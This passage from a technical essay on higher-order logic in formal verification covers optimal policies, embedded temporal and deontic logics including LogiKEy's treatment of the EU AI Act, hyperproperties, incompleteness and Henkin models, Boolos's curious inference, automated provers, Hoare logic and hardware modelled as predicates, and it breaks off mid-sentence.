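Here π and π′ have type state → action, and EU has type (state → action) → real. If a policy can depend on past states, its argument is a list of states instead. A machine with twelve states and two actions has 4,096 policies, so a formula could list them all. With infinitely many states there are uncountably many policies, so the quantifier over functions can't be replaced by such a list.

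HOL also lets us ask whether an optimal policy exists, because there may not be one. Suppose a machine that stops at step n, counting from 1, gets utility 1 − 1/n, and a machine that never stops gets 0. Every policy that stops is then worse than one that stops a step later, and never stopping is worse than stopping at step 2.

As with safety, a proof can often avoid the quantifier by finding a suitable witness. Suppose each action a in state s earns a bounded reward R(s, a), and that rewards count for less by a factor γ < 1 with each step of delay. Look for a bounded function V from states to numbers such that, for every s and a,

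V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V in the next state)

Then no policy has an expected value greater than V(s) from state s. If π's actions make the inequality an equality in every state, its expected value from s is exactly V(s), so π is optimal. This is the idea behind Richard Bellman's dynamic programming. Once we have V, the conditions quantify only over states and actions, just as the conditions on a proposed invariant quantify only over states.

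Not every comparison of behaviours needs higher-order logic. Local robustness of an image classifier f means that small changes to an image x₀ do not change its label:

∀x. (|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) → f(x) = f(x₀)

An image is a fixed number of real numbers and f is a fixed function, so the formula is first-order over the reals, though proving it for a large network is a separate problem. The test-versus-deployment requirement is also first-order if the system is deterministic and gives a single reply of limited length. It is then ∀x. Reply(x, test) = Reply(x, real), where x is the task. The higher-order version is for systems that act over an unlimited time, because a run is then an infinite sequence.

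### Generic specifications

Gordon argued for higher-order logic in 1985 on the grounds that signals are functions of time. In *More Reasons Why Higher-Order Logic is a Good Formalism* (1990), Joyce added two advantages, generic specifications and embedded formalisms, after using both to verify a small microprocessor. In a 1991 message to users of the HOL system, *why h.o.l. ?*, Joyce asked whether anyone could suggest more.

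A generic specification uses variables for the functions and types that the proof does not depend on. Joyce's example is an arithmetic unit that increments a number, adds two numbers, subtracts one from the other, or outputs zero, depending on two control signals. A conventional specification defines each operation on 16-bit words. Joyce replaces the operations with the function variables incfun, addfun, subfun and zerofun, and the type of 16-bit words with a type variable. Any theorem proved about the unit then holds for every word length and every choice of the four functions. Avra Cohn had found that one level of the proof for Viper, a commercial microprocessor, concerned only the flow of control and needed no analysis of the arithmetic. Similarly, if a proof about a machine does not depend on how its controller chooses actions, the controller can be a function variable, and the theorem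 holds for every controller.

Joyce acknowledges that a simpler language could offer the same facility through a special construct, and gives the example of OBJ, a language based on first-order equations that has modules with parameters. But each special construct needs its own proof rules, which make a reliable verification system harder to build. Higher-order logic doesn't need a special construct for this because its function variables are ordinary variables.

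### Embedding one logic in another

Joyce's other advantage concerns notation. When a processor asks memory for data, its request signal must stay on until memory acknowledges it. In ordinary logical notation this is

∀t. req(t) → ∀n. (∀m. m < n → ¬ack(t+m)) → req(t+n)

Few people can read that at sight. Temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and expresses the same requirement as req → (req U ack), where U stands for "until". HOL can define these operators as functions. A temporal formula P is a predicate of time, of type time → bool, and an operator turns such predicates into new ones:

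□P = λt. ∀n. P(t+n) ("always P, from now on")

◇P = λt. ∃n. P(t+n) ("P now or later")

P U Q = λt. ∀n. (∀m. m < n → ¬Q(t+m)) → P(t+n)

This version of "until" does not require that Q ever happens, so Joyce states separately that memory eventually acknowledges every request. The rules of temporal logic become theorems, which the kernel checks like any others. One rule is that if P, whenever true, remains true at the next moment unless Q holds, then P, once true, holds until Q. The theorem quantifies over P and Q, and its proof is by induction on n.

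Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, apply the same method to obligations. Their framework, LogiKEy, is meant for building systems that reason about ethical and legal rules, including components that assess an AI system's proposed actions before it carries them out. Possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be, take the place of moments. A sentence φ is the set of worlds in which it is true, so it has type world → bool. In standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation, "it ought to be that φ" is

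O(φ) = λw. ∀v. Ideal(w, v) → φ(v)

Ideal(w, v) means that v is a world in which everyone does what they ought to by the standards of w. The operator O has type (world → bool) → (world → bool), and a formula is valid if it is true in every world. The one further assumption is that every world has at least one ideal alternative, so O(φ) and O(¬φ) are never both true, since φ would have to be both true and false in that alternative.

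Benzmüller and colleagues tested this logic on a case involving the EU's data protection law. Leaving out some details, they start from four premises:

- A company ought to process personal data lawfully: O(lawful).
- If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them: ¬lawful → O(erase).
- Under a contract with the customer, it ought to keep the data if it processes them lawfully: O(lawful → ¬erase).
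- It has processed the data unlawfully: ¬lawful.

The premises are inconsistent in this logic, although people find nothing contradictory in them. The first and third premises imply that the company keeps the data in every ideal world, so O(¬erase) is true. The second and fourth imply that O(erase) is true. Isabelle's automatic provers found the contradiction within milliseconds. Since everything follows from a contradiction, they also derived an obligation to kill somebody called Mary, which the researchers had included as a test.

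The logic fails because it has only one standard, the ideal worlds, and gives no guidance on what to do after a violation. A logic called system E, due to the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, ranks the worlds instead. "Given φ, it ought to be that ψ" then means that ψ is true in all the best φ-worlds:

O(ψ | φ) = λw. ∀v. (φ(v) ∧ ∀y. (φ(y) → v ≥ y)) → ψ(v)

where v ≥ y means that v is at least as good as y. Three worlds show that the premises are now consistent. In the best, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. In the second best, it processes them unlawfully and erases them. In the worst, it processes them unlawfully and keeps them. The best world overall is lawful, the best unlawful world is one where the company erases the data, and the best lawful world is one where it keeps them, so all three obligations hold even if the actual world is one of the unlawful ones. Isabelle's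 model finder, Nitpick, also found a model, and the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed.

The embedding of system E takes about thirty lines in Isabelle. Benzmüller and colleagues proved on paper that it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL under Henkin semantics. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) describes current work to carry out such proofs in Isabelle. This also requires a "deep" embedding, which represents the formulas of the embedded logic as data and defines their truth step by step, so that Isabelle can compare it with the "shallow" embedding above. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* automated the comparison, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends it to modal logic with quantifiers.

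A formula of system E often becomes first-order once the definitions are unfolded, because it then quantifies only over worlds. HOL makes it possible to define the operators inside the logic, and some ethical theories also need its higher-order quantifiers. One example is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument, formalised in LogiKEy, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. It assumes that agents need these for any purpose. The formalisation treats purposes as properties, so this premise quantifies over properties.

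Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, tried the method on the Act. Standard deontic logic was adequate for Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, and Isabelle's tools derived the right conclusions from it. A logic with conditional obligations worked for obligations that arise when others are broken, such as a provider's duty to correct or withdraw a system that doesn't comply. Duties that fall on particular parties, such as importers, were harder. Nitpick could not confirm that a logic designed for them was consistent, presumably because that logic has only infinite models. The experiments did not cover the Act's references to beliefs, deadlines and exceptions, or vague phrases such as "strictly necessary". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) has since used LogiKEy's embeddings to check language models' reasoning against different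 logics.

### Quantifying over single runs

Many hyperproperties need much less than HOL. HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs to LTL, a standard temporal logic. In HyperLTL, noninterference for a machine that keeps receiving inputs is

∀π ∀π′. □(public inputs agree in π and π′) → □(public outputs agree in π and π′)

Here π and π′ stand for runs. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) describes the quantifiers as ranging over the runs of one given machine "in typical first-order fashion". HyperLTL treats a run as an individual, whereas HOL treats it as a function. A model checker can decide whether a machine with finitely many states satisfies any given HyperLTL formula, though some formulas take enormous amounts of time. Clarkson and Schneider believe that second-order logic can express all hyperproperties, which would make the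 full hierarchy of types unnecessary for them.

According to *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025), LTL has the same power as first-order logic over the moments of a run, and a well-known extension of LTL has the power of second-order logic, which adds quantifiers over sets of moments. Neither can compare two runs, because these quantifiers range only over the moments of a single run, or sets of them.

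HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge, which distributed systems use to make several parties act at the same time. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents, simplified here to a machine with four runs. The four runs start with aaa, aab, aac and abc, and each then repeats d forever. Agent 1 cannot tell b from c, and agent 2 cannot tell a from b.

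Suppose the actual run is aaa. Both agents know that the second letter is a, because both can tell aaa from abc. But agent 2 cannot rule out aab. In aab, agent 1 could not rule out aac, and in aac, agent 2 could not rule out abc, where the second letter is b. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows the second letter is a, and the fact is not common knowledge. Longer runs can make this chain as long as we like, so no fixed number of quantifiers over single runs is enough to express common knowledge.

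Beutner and colleagues therefore add quantifiers over sets of runs. Let Alike(p, q) mean that at least one agent cannot tell p from q. Then φ is common knowledge in run r if

∃X. X(r) ∧ (∀p ∀q. (X(p) ∧ T(q) ∧ Alike(p, q)) → X(q)) ∧ (∀p. X(p) → φ(p))

This has the same form as the claim that a machine has an invariant that proves it safe. In both cases, a set contains the starting point, is closed under steps, and lies within the acceptable cases. Here the members of the set X are runs instead of states, and a step leads from one run to another that some agent cannot tell apart from it.

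With this extension, no algorithm can decide every formula of the logic, even for machines with finitely many states. Beutner and colleagues' tool, HySO, can still decide many formulas by approximating X from below and above. It can stop as soon as one of the approximations is enough to decide the formula, but this may never happen.

Questions about a finite record of past runs are easier. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) gives the first algorithm for checking such formulas, including common knowledge, on runs as they are observed. In *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026) prove that the problem becomes decidable if the runs form a tree, which stores shared beginnings only once, or more generally a graph whose only cycles are final states that repeat for ever. If the sets of runs are restricted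 to smallest closed sets, which is enough for common knowledge, the time for a fixed formula grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. For the more general graphs it can grow exponentially, because a small graph can contain very many runs.

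## What does the extra expressiveness cost?

### Why no proof system is complete

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any formula true in every model of some first-order axioms has a proof from those axioms. Higher-order logic offers no such guarantee under the standard semantics. Any proof system that proves only valid formulas, and whose proofs a computer can check, will leave some valid formulas without a proof.

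No sound proof system can prove every valid second-order formula, because second-order axioms can describe the natural numbers exactly. Let A be the conjunction of Dedekind's three axioms and the usual equations for addition and multiplication. Every model of A is a copy of the natural numbers, so an arithmetical sentence φ is true of the natural numbers exactly when A → φ is valid. If a sound proof system could prove every valid formula, a computer could go through all possible proofs, pick out those that end in a formula A → φ with φ arithmetical, and so list exactly the truths of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computer can produce such a list.

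The same limit applies to claims about machines. Gödel's coding turns "this program never halts" into a sentence of arithmetic. If every program that runs for ever had a proof that it does, we could find out whether any given program halts by running it while searching for such a proof. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So for any proof assistant with sound rules, some program runs for ever but the assistant cannot prove that it does. If we wire that program to the tank so that the tank overflows exactly when the program halts, the tank is safe, but the proof assistant cannot prove it.

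First-order theories of arithmetic also leave some truths unproved. Second-order axioms do determine the natural numbers, but no set of rules derives everything that follows from them.

Whether a second-order sentence is valid can depend on an open question of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis. This is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as the natural numbers or as many as the real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) constructs a second-order sentence that has a model if and only if the hypothesis is true. The sentence describes a domain made up of a copy of the natural numbers and all sets of them, in which every subset is either as large as the whole domain or no larger than the natural numbers. Second-order logic can express "as large as" because it means that a suitable function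 exists. A second sentence has a model if and only if the hypothesis is false. Exactly one of the two sentences therefore has no model, which makes its negation valid, but the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not settle which one it is.

### Henkin's models

In 1950 Leon Henkin recovered completeness by changing what the quantifiers mean. A Henkin model has a domain of individuals and a separate collection of predicates, relations and functions on that domain. "Every predicate" then means every predicate in the collection. The collection may leave some out, but it must satisfy the axioms of choice and comprehension. Comprehension is the requirement that every formula φ defines a predicate:

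∃R ∀x. R(x) ↔ φ(x)

In Church's system, the term λx. φ(x) already denotes such an R. Henkin proved that a formula follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in all Henkin models.

A standard model is a Henkin model whose collection contains everything. The rules of HOL proof assistants are also sound for the other Henkin models. The earlier compactness argument applies to Henkin models, so some Henkin model of the second-order axioms for the natural numbers contains the nonstandard number c. The induction axiom is true in that model because its collection omits the set of ordinary numbers.

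Adding another axiom cannot exclude such models. For example, ∀X ∃Y ∀x. X(x) ↔ Y(x) does not force the collection to contain every predicate. X and Y range over the same collection, so the formula is true in every Henkin model.

Read in Henkin's way, higher-order logic is first-order logic with several sorts of variable. Leivant gives the translation. Sets become objects of a sort of their own, and a new relation E(x, p) means that x is a member of p. The induction axiom becomes

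∀p. (E(0, p) ∧ ∀t. (E(t, p) → E(t+1, p))) → ∀t. E(t, p)

where p ranges over the objects of the sort "set". A few axioms describe E, for example that sets with the same members are equal, and each formula gets its own comprehension axiom. A second-order formula then has a proof exactly when its translation has a first-order proof from these axioms. The method extends to all higher types. McCarthy was therefore right about proofs when he told Gordon that first-order logic suffices "with suitable extensions".

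Dedekind proved that all structures satisfying the axioms are copies of each other. A weaker form of this result survives because his theorem can be proved within second-order logic. Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, calls this weaker form internal categoricity. Any two versions of the natural numbers inside the same Henkin model are copies of each other, even if both are nonstandard, but versions from unrelated Henkin models may differ.

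### Logic or set theory?

W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". *Henkin on Nominalism and Higher-Order Logic* (Fernandes 2022) attributes two charges to him: that the logic is committed to the existence of sets, and that it is committed to more sets than its language can refer to. Quine thought that logic should not depend on which objects exist, and Leivant connects this view to a theorem of Per Lindström. Roughly, first-order logic is the strongest logic that is compact and in which every countable set of sentences with a model has a countable model. Compactness prevents a logic from distinguishing the finite from the infinite, and the second condition prevents it from distinguishing one infinite size from another. Second-order logic can make both distinctions, so by Quine's test it is mathematics. The continuum hypothesis example supports Quine, because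 it turns a question of validity into a question about uncountable sets.

Defenders have several replies. Hilbert and Ackermann pointed out in 1928 that first-order logic already relies on the notion of an arbitrary relation, because a valid formula is one that is true however we interpret its predicate letters. Henkin proposed an interpretation of higher-order logic that does without sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms of second-order logic are true in a domain with a single object, so they commit us to far less than set theory does. Stewart Shapiro, who defended second-order logic in a 1991 book, recommended defining truth for second-order sentences in second-order set theory. But we can then ask what the sentences of that background theory mean, and so on without end.

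Väänänen finds it "very difficult to see any real difference" between the second-order and set-theoretic positions. A mathematician who asserts something about the natural numbers needs a proof, and a proof from the second-order axioms also holds in nonstandard Henkin models, just as a proof in first-order set theory holds in nonstandard models of set theory. The positions differ more over existence. The axioms of second-order logic cannot prove that any infinite structure exists, because they are true even in a domain with one object. Such a proof needs a separate "large domain assumption", which HOL proof assistants make by postulating an infinite type. Väänänen considers the need for this assumption a weakness of second-order logic that set theory solves easily.

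Väänänen's point about proofs seems decisive for verification. Both sides accept the same derivations, and a proof of ∀r. Run(r) → Safe(r) covers every run of the model, including runs that no formula defines.

### Boolos's curious inference

The proof assistant still offers its users direct definitions, such as the one-line definition of reachability, and strong comprehension axioms. These can also make proofs much shorter, as Gödel noted in 1936. George Boolos published a striking example in 1987, with five premises:

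f(x, e) = s(e)

f(e, s(y)) = s(s(f(e, y)))

f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))

d(e)

∀x. d(x) → d(s(x))

If e is the initial state of a machine and s(x) is the state after x, then the last two premises mean that d is an invariant. The conclusion, d(f(s(s(s(s(e)))), s(s(s(s(e)))))), means that d is true of one particular state.

To see how far away that state is, we can read e as 1 and s as adding one. The conclusion is then d(f(5, 5)). The first two equations give f(1, y) = 2y. The third then gives f(2, y) = 2^y and makes f(3, y) a tower of y twos, so f(3, 4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. f(4, 3) is also 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of five twos already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger than f(4, 4).

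The obvious first-order proof starts from d(1) and uses the last premise to derive d(2), d(3) and so on up to d(f(5, 5)). Lemmas do not shorten it enough to make it practical. In *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Ketland (2022) describes even the shortest proof in a standard first-order system as astronomically huge. In a message to other Isabelle users, he gives its size as at least an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

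The second-order proof takes a page or two when written out in full. Call a set inductive if it contains e and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set:

N(x) means ∀X. (X(e) ∧ ∀y. (X(y) → X(s(y)))) → X(x)

N is itself inductive. Now call x good if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. The proof has four steps:

1. e is good. First, f(e, e) = s(e) is in N. If f(e, y) is in N, then so is f(e, s(y)), which is two applications of s further on. By induction, f(e, y) is in N for every y in N.
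2. If x is good, so is s(x). First, f(s(x), e) = s(e) is in N. If f(s(x), y) is in N, then f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y)) is in N too, because x is good.
3. Starting from e, four uses of step 2 show that s(s(s(s(e)))) is good. It is also in N, so f(s(s(s(s(e)))), s(s(s(s(e))))) is in N.
4. The last two premises mean that d is inductive, so d is true of everything in N, including this object.

The inductions in steps 1 and 2 replace X in the definition of N with "f(x, y) is in N", taken as a property of y. This property quantifies over all sets, including the set it defines. Logicians call such definitions impredicative, and full comprehension permits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weaker forms of comprehension usually suffice in mathematical practice.

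The short proof translates into a first-order one if we add a sort of sets and Leivant's comprehension axioms to the five premises. The original first-order proof is so long because it uses only the five premises. The saving therefore does not depend on the grammar of second-order logic.

### Searching for proofs automatically

Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown checked Boolos's proof in two proof assistants, Omega and Mizar, before Ketland divided it into fourteen lemmas for Isabelle. In those projects people supplied the argument. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five automatic provers for higher-order logic could find it, with a limit of 300 seconds of processor time.

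The provers of 2022 could not solve it from the premises alone. When the researchers added definitions of "inductive" and "f(x, y) is in N", E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E found the necessary lemmas itself, including the one in step 2. Merging the two definitions into one cut E's time to 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, depending on how the definition was written, but no other prover succeeded with the merged version.

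The provers lacked the definitions because they are designed not to invent lemmas. Inventing a lemma and then using it corresponds to a rule that logicians call cut. Since there are infinitely many possible lemmas, provers generally search for proofs without cut, which excludes some short proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues propose letting provers introduce definitions in a controlled way, perhaps with machine learning. Otherwise, a person or an AI system that writes proofs has to suggest them.

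A related obstacle is unification, the task of finding values for variables that make two expressions equal. In first-order logic an algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists, and if so can find a most general one. With function variables there may be several unrelated solutions. The equation F(a) = g(a, a), for example, has four:

- F = λx. g(x, x)
- F = λx. g(x, a)
- F = λx. g(a, x)
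- F = λx. g(a, a)

To apply the induction axiom, a prover has to find a P that makes P(t) equal to the goal, which is a higher-order unification problem. Leivant cites Warren Goldfarb's 1981 proof that unification is undecidable even for second-order terms. It is manageable when every function variable is applied only to distinct bound variables, and this case is common enough in practice that proof assistants rely on it.

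Many goals in a proof assistant need no higher-order reasoning, and first-order provers can handle them. *An LCF-Style Interface between HOL and First-Order Logic* (Hurd, 2002) describes the translation. Function application becomes an explicit operation @, so m + n turns into @(@(+, m), n), and a fixed set of basic functions replaces λ-terms. The first-order prover then tries to derive a contradiction from the negated goal. If it succeeds, the proof assistant repeats each step as an inference in HOL, which the kernel checks. By 2002, the build of the standard HOL theories used one such prover for 1,726 subgoals.

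### What no algorithm can decide

Other limits apply in any logic. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties that depend only on the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose that a program g has the property and that a program which never returns anything lacks it. (If it is the other way round, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program p halts, we can build a new program that runs p and then does what g does. This program computes the same function as g if p halts and never returns anything if p does not, so it has the property exactly when p halts. An algorithm that decides whether programs have the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

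Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular program has the property, or to build a tool that sometimes answers "unknown". Programmers can also write programs with a proof in mind, or use machines with finitely many states. The theorem does not cover some questions about how a program runs. For example, running a program for a thousand steps shows whether it halts within that limit.

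Undecidable problems also differ in difficulty. In *On Computability of Logical Approaches to Branching-Time Property Verification of Programs*, Tsukada (2020) compares verification problems with the logical problems that tools reduce them to. If a program is unsafe, a search will eventually find a violation, but no method can confirm safety in every case. Solving Horn clauses is exactly as hard as verifying safety, so translating a safety problem into them adds no difficulty in this sense.

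The choice of logic matters for properties of the whole tree of possible runs, such as "from every reachable state the machine can return to its initial state". Tsukada shows that verifying these properties is as hard as deciding truth in first-order arithmetic with operators for the smallest and largest solutions of recursive definitions. Deciding truth in the higher-order version of this arithmetic is harder, but still far easier than in second-order arithmetic, because the higher-order version does not allow negation of predicate variables. Tsukada cautions that these comparisons do not show which approach works best in practice.

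### Hoare logic and its oracle

Hoare logic, which C. A. R. Hoare introduced in 1969, is a proof system for programs. Its basic statement, {φ} Π {ψ}, means that if φ is true before program Π runs, and Π terminates, then ψ is true afterwards. For a countdown on whole numbers we might want to prove

{x ≥ 0} while x > 0 do x := x − 1 {x = 0}

The rule for loops requires an invariant, here x ≥ 0. One pass of the loop preserves it, since x is at least 1 before the subtraction. When the loop ends, x ≥ 0 is still true and x > 0 is false, so x = 0. The last step relies on arithmetic, which the rules for programs do not provide.

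The statement {true} Π {false} is true exactly when Π never halts, so no system with checkable proofs can prove all true statements of this kind. In 1978 Stephen Cook separated the difficulty of reasoning about programs from the difficulty of proving the first-order implications that this reasoning needs. *Higher-order Constrained Horn Clauses for Higher-order Program Verification* (Jochems, 2020) explains that Hoare logic for simple programs is complete if an oracle supplies all the true implications it needs and the language of φ and ψ can express the required invariants.

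Edmund Clarke showed in 1979 that for some programming languages, no Hoare logic with first-order assertions can be both sound and relatively complete. His example combines recursion, global variables, procedures defined inside others, procedures as arguments, and the usual rule that names in a procedure keep the meaning they had where it was defined. Even if each variable can take only finitely many values, chains of procedure calls in such a language can serve as unlimited memory, so whether a program halts is undecidable. But a computer can answer any first-order question about a finite domain, so with a sound and relatively complete logic it could list all the programs that never halt. It could then decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

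Higher-order assertions can help with programs that pass functions around. Jochems gives a Hoare logic for a small functional language, with assertions that may describe functions and relations. The logic is sound, and it is complete relative to an oracle that decides which assertions are true, but that oracle must now decide statements of higher-order logic.

### Fragments that a computer can handle

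Ernst and Hookway observed in *The Use of Higher Order Logic in Program Verification* (1976) that higher-order logic often makes it much easier to express what a program does, but that theorem proving in it is hard to mechanise. They identified special classes of higher-order formulas that a computer can process efficiently and showed how these arise naturally in verifying programs.

A modern example extends the Horn clauses of the earlier Fibonacci program to programs whose functions take other functions as arguments. Jochems considers a program iter that, given a function f, a starting value s and a number n, applies f repeatedly with the numbers 1 to n. With addition as f and 0 as s, the result is the sum of those numbers, and the claim to verify is that this sum is at least n. A suitable invariant for the result m is

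(∀x ∀y ∀z. (f(x, y, z) ∧ x > 0) → z > y) ∧ s ≥ 0 → m ≥ n

Here f(x, y, z) means that f applied to x and y gives z. The invariant is that the result is at least n if f always returns more than its second argument when its first is positive, and the starting value is not negative. It holds because each step from n − 1 to n raises the result by at least one. One way to solve the clauses is to replace functions with data that represent them, which makes the clauses first-order so that existing solvers can handle them.

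Another way to gain automation is to use monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets but not over relations. Büchi showed that an algorithm can decide whether any sentence of this logic about the natural numbers with the successor function is true, and Rabin showed the same for the infinite tree in which every node has two successors. Their algorithms translate formulas into finite-state machines that read an infinite sequence or tree. These results do not extend to the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, because there a number can encode a pair, so a set of numbers can represent a relation.

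Rabin's tree can represent all possible runs of a machine. In 2006 Luke Ong proved that monadic second-order properties remain decidable for the trees that higher-order functional programs generate, provided the data take only finitely many values. A program's order is how deeply its functions take functions as arguments, and checking a program of order n takes, in the worst case, time that grows as an exponential tower of height n. Tools often do much better than the worst case. Jochems reports that one of them, HorSat2, could handle thousands of program rules, but that as of 2020 MoCHi, a verifier for part of OCaml, could not handle programs longer than a few hundred lines.

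Checking a finite machine also takes longer when the specification is higher-order. Lange and Somla, in *The Complexity of Model Checking Higher Order Fixpoint Logic*, study a temporal logic with variables for sets of states, functions on such sets, functions on those functions, and so on. The tank's 12 reachable states form 4,096 different sets, and the number of functions from sets to sets is 4,096 to the power of 4,096, which has 14,797 digits. Lange and Somla prove that checking is always possible, but that no exponential tower of fixed height bounds the time for all formulas. For formulas of type order at most k, a tower of height k + 1 is enough.

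### Tools

Verification tools combine expressiveness and automation in different ways.

| Tools | Logic | What the computer does by itself | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-based verifiers, such as Dafny | First-order logic with built-in arithmetic, arrays and other data | Most proof steps, once the user has written specifications and loop invariants | Checking code during development |
| TLA+ | First-order set theory with temporal operators | Exhaustive search of small instances, and single steps of a written proof | Designs of distributed systems |
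| ACL2 | First-order logic with recursive functions and induction | Simplification and many inductions, guided by lemmas from the user | Processors and other hardware |
| Automatic HOL provers, such as E, Leo-III and Zipperposition | Higher-order logic | The whole search; in 2022, three solved Boolos's problem after people supplied two definitions | Single goals, often from proof assistants |
| HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order logic | Many subgoals, partly through the automatic provers above | Software, hardware and mathematics |
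| Lean and Rocq | Dependent type theory | Routine steps and calculations, through programs called tactics | Mathematics and software |

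## How can a machine be described by constraints?

In a constraint-oriented description of a machine, each component or requirement contributes a condition on behaviour, and the machine may do anything that satisfies all the conditions. An ordinary program instead specifies what to do next. The tank's step relation, for example, combines a condition on the flow of water with a condition on the switch, and the tank may take any step that meets both.

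Engineers can write the conditions separately and add new ones without changing the old ones. A new condition can only remove possible runs of the machine, so any property that held for each run still holds for each remaining run. However, enough conditions may rule out every run.

### Circuits as predicates

Joyce credits Keith Hanna with the idea of using higher-order logic to describe hardware, and Mike Gordon developed the version that follows. A device is a predicate that is true of exactly those combinations of signals that can occur together on its external wires. For example, an inverter turns a high voltage (True) into a low one (False) and vice versa. If it takes one unit of time to respond, then

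Inv(i, o) means ∀t. o(t+1) = ¬i(t)

where i and o are functions from time to truth values. Nothing in the notation marks i as the input. Melham explains the advantage of this with the N-type transistor, which connects wires s and d when a third wire, g, is high:

Ntran(g, s, d) means g → (d = s)

Current can flow either way between s and d, so neither is always the input, and a function from inputs to outputs would be an awkward description. But the formula doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Tony Hoare pointed out that one might conclude from it that putting opposite values on s and d forces g to be low.

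When two devices are joined at a wire, the signal on the wire has to satisfy both devices' predicates, so the formula for the pair is the conjunction of the two predicates. We hide an internal wire w by putting ∃w in front of the formula. Because a signal is a function of time, ∃w means "there exists a function of time w". According to Melham, both operations come from an algebra of concurrent systems by George Milne and Robin Milner.

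An inverter itself consists of four parts: a power source on wire p, a ground on wire q, an N-type transistor between q and the output, and a P-type transistor, which conducts when its control wire is low, between p and the output. If we ignore delay and consider a single moment, the formula is

∃p ∃q. p ∧ ¬q ∧ (i → o = q) ∧ (¬i → o = p)

The first two conditions make p true and q false. Substituting these values leaves (i → ¬o) ∧ (¬i → o), which is equivalent to o = ¬i.

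### Two inverters in series

Now connect the output of one inverter to the input of another, with a delay of one unit in each:

Two(i, o) means ∃w. Inv(i, w) ∧ Inv(w, o)

The pair should reproduce its input two units later:

Delay(i, o) means ∀t. o(t+2) = i(t)

The design is correct if it implies the specification, that is, if ∀i ∀o. Two(i, o) → Delay(i, o). To prove this, take any i and o that satisfy Two, with w as the signal on the hidden wire. The second inverter gives o(t+2) = ¬w(t+1) and the first gives w(t+1) = ¬i(t). The two negations cancel, so o(t+2) = i(t).

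The converse is also true. If o(t+2) = i(t) for every t, let w(0) be ¬o(1) and let w(t+1) be ¬i(t). This w satisfies both inverters, so the design and the specification are equivalent. Melham considers equivalence practical only for small devices, because a specification equivalent to a detailed model of a large device would be about as hard to understand as the model. If the design only has to imply the specification, the specification can leave out detail. For example, it might require only that if the input never changes, the output equals it from moment 2 onwards, which is true of both the two inverters and a plain wire.

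Implication also lets engineers verify a design in layers. If a transistor circuit implies Inv, we can put it in place of each Inv in Two, and the result still implies Delay. Each kind of component therefore needs only one proof. Melham and Norrish, in *Modelling Hardware in Higher Order Logic*, apply this to an adder of any width. An adder for n + 1 bits is an adder for n bits plus a one-bit adder for the top bit, joined by a hidden wire that carries a bit c from one to the other. The design deals in bits, but the specification is about the numbers they represent:

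2ⁿ × carry-out + sum = a + b + carry-in

The proof is by induction on n. The n-bit part guarantees 2ⁿc + s = a + b + carry-in. The top adder guarantees 2 × carry-out + s′ = a′ + b′ + c, where s′, a′ and b′ are the top bits. Multiplying the second equation by 2ⁿ and adding it to the first cancels 2ⁿc, which leaves the specification for n + 1 bits.

### Contradictory constraints

Suppose that a mistake in the layout ties the wire between the two inverters to both power and ground. Let Pwr(w) mean that w(t) is True for every t, and Gnd(w) that it is False for every t. The design is then

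Short(i, o) means ∃w. Inv(i, w) ∧ Inv(w, o) ∧ Pwr(w) ∧ Gnd(w)

No signal w is both always true and always false, so Short(i, o) is false for every i and o. An implication with a false left side is true, so we can prove that Short implies Delay. We can also prove that Short implies the opposite specification, o(t+2) = ¬i(t), or any other.

In *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, Paulson (2023) recalls that Gordon called this kind of theorem "partial correctness". A program is partially correct if it gives the right answer whenever it terminates. Paulson adds that a real circuit with such a fault would melt rather than deliver the wrong answer.

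Nobody would create this short circuit on purpose, but some faults cause one only for certain inputs. Suppose the mistake ties w to power alone:

Stuck(i, o) means ∃w. Inv(i, w) ∧ Inv(w, o) ∧ Pwr(w)

The first inverter requires w(t+1) = ¬i(t), and the power source requires w(t+1) to be True, so i(t) must be False at every moment. The second inverter then makes o False from moment 1 onwards, so o(t+2) = i(t) because both are always False. The faulty circuit meets the specification because its model excludes every input except a constant low signal, although other equipment could still send a high one.

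Michael Fourman suggested the remedy, which is to prove a second theorem about the design M:

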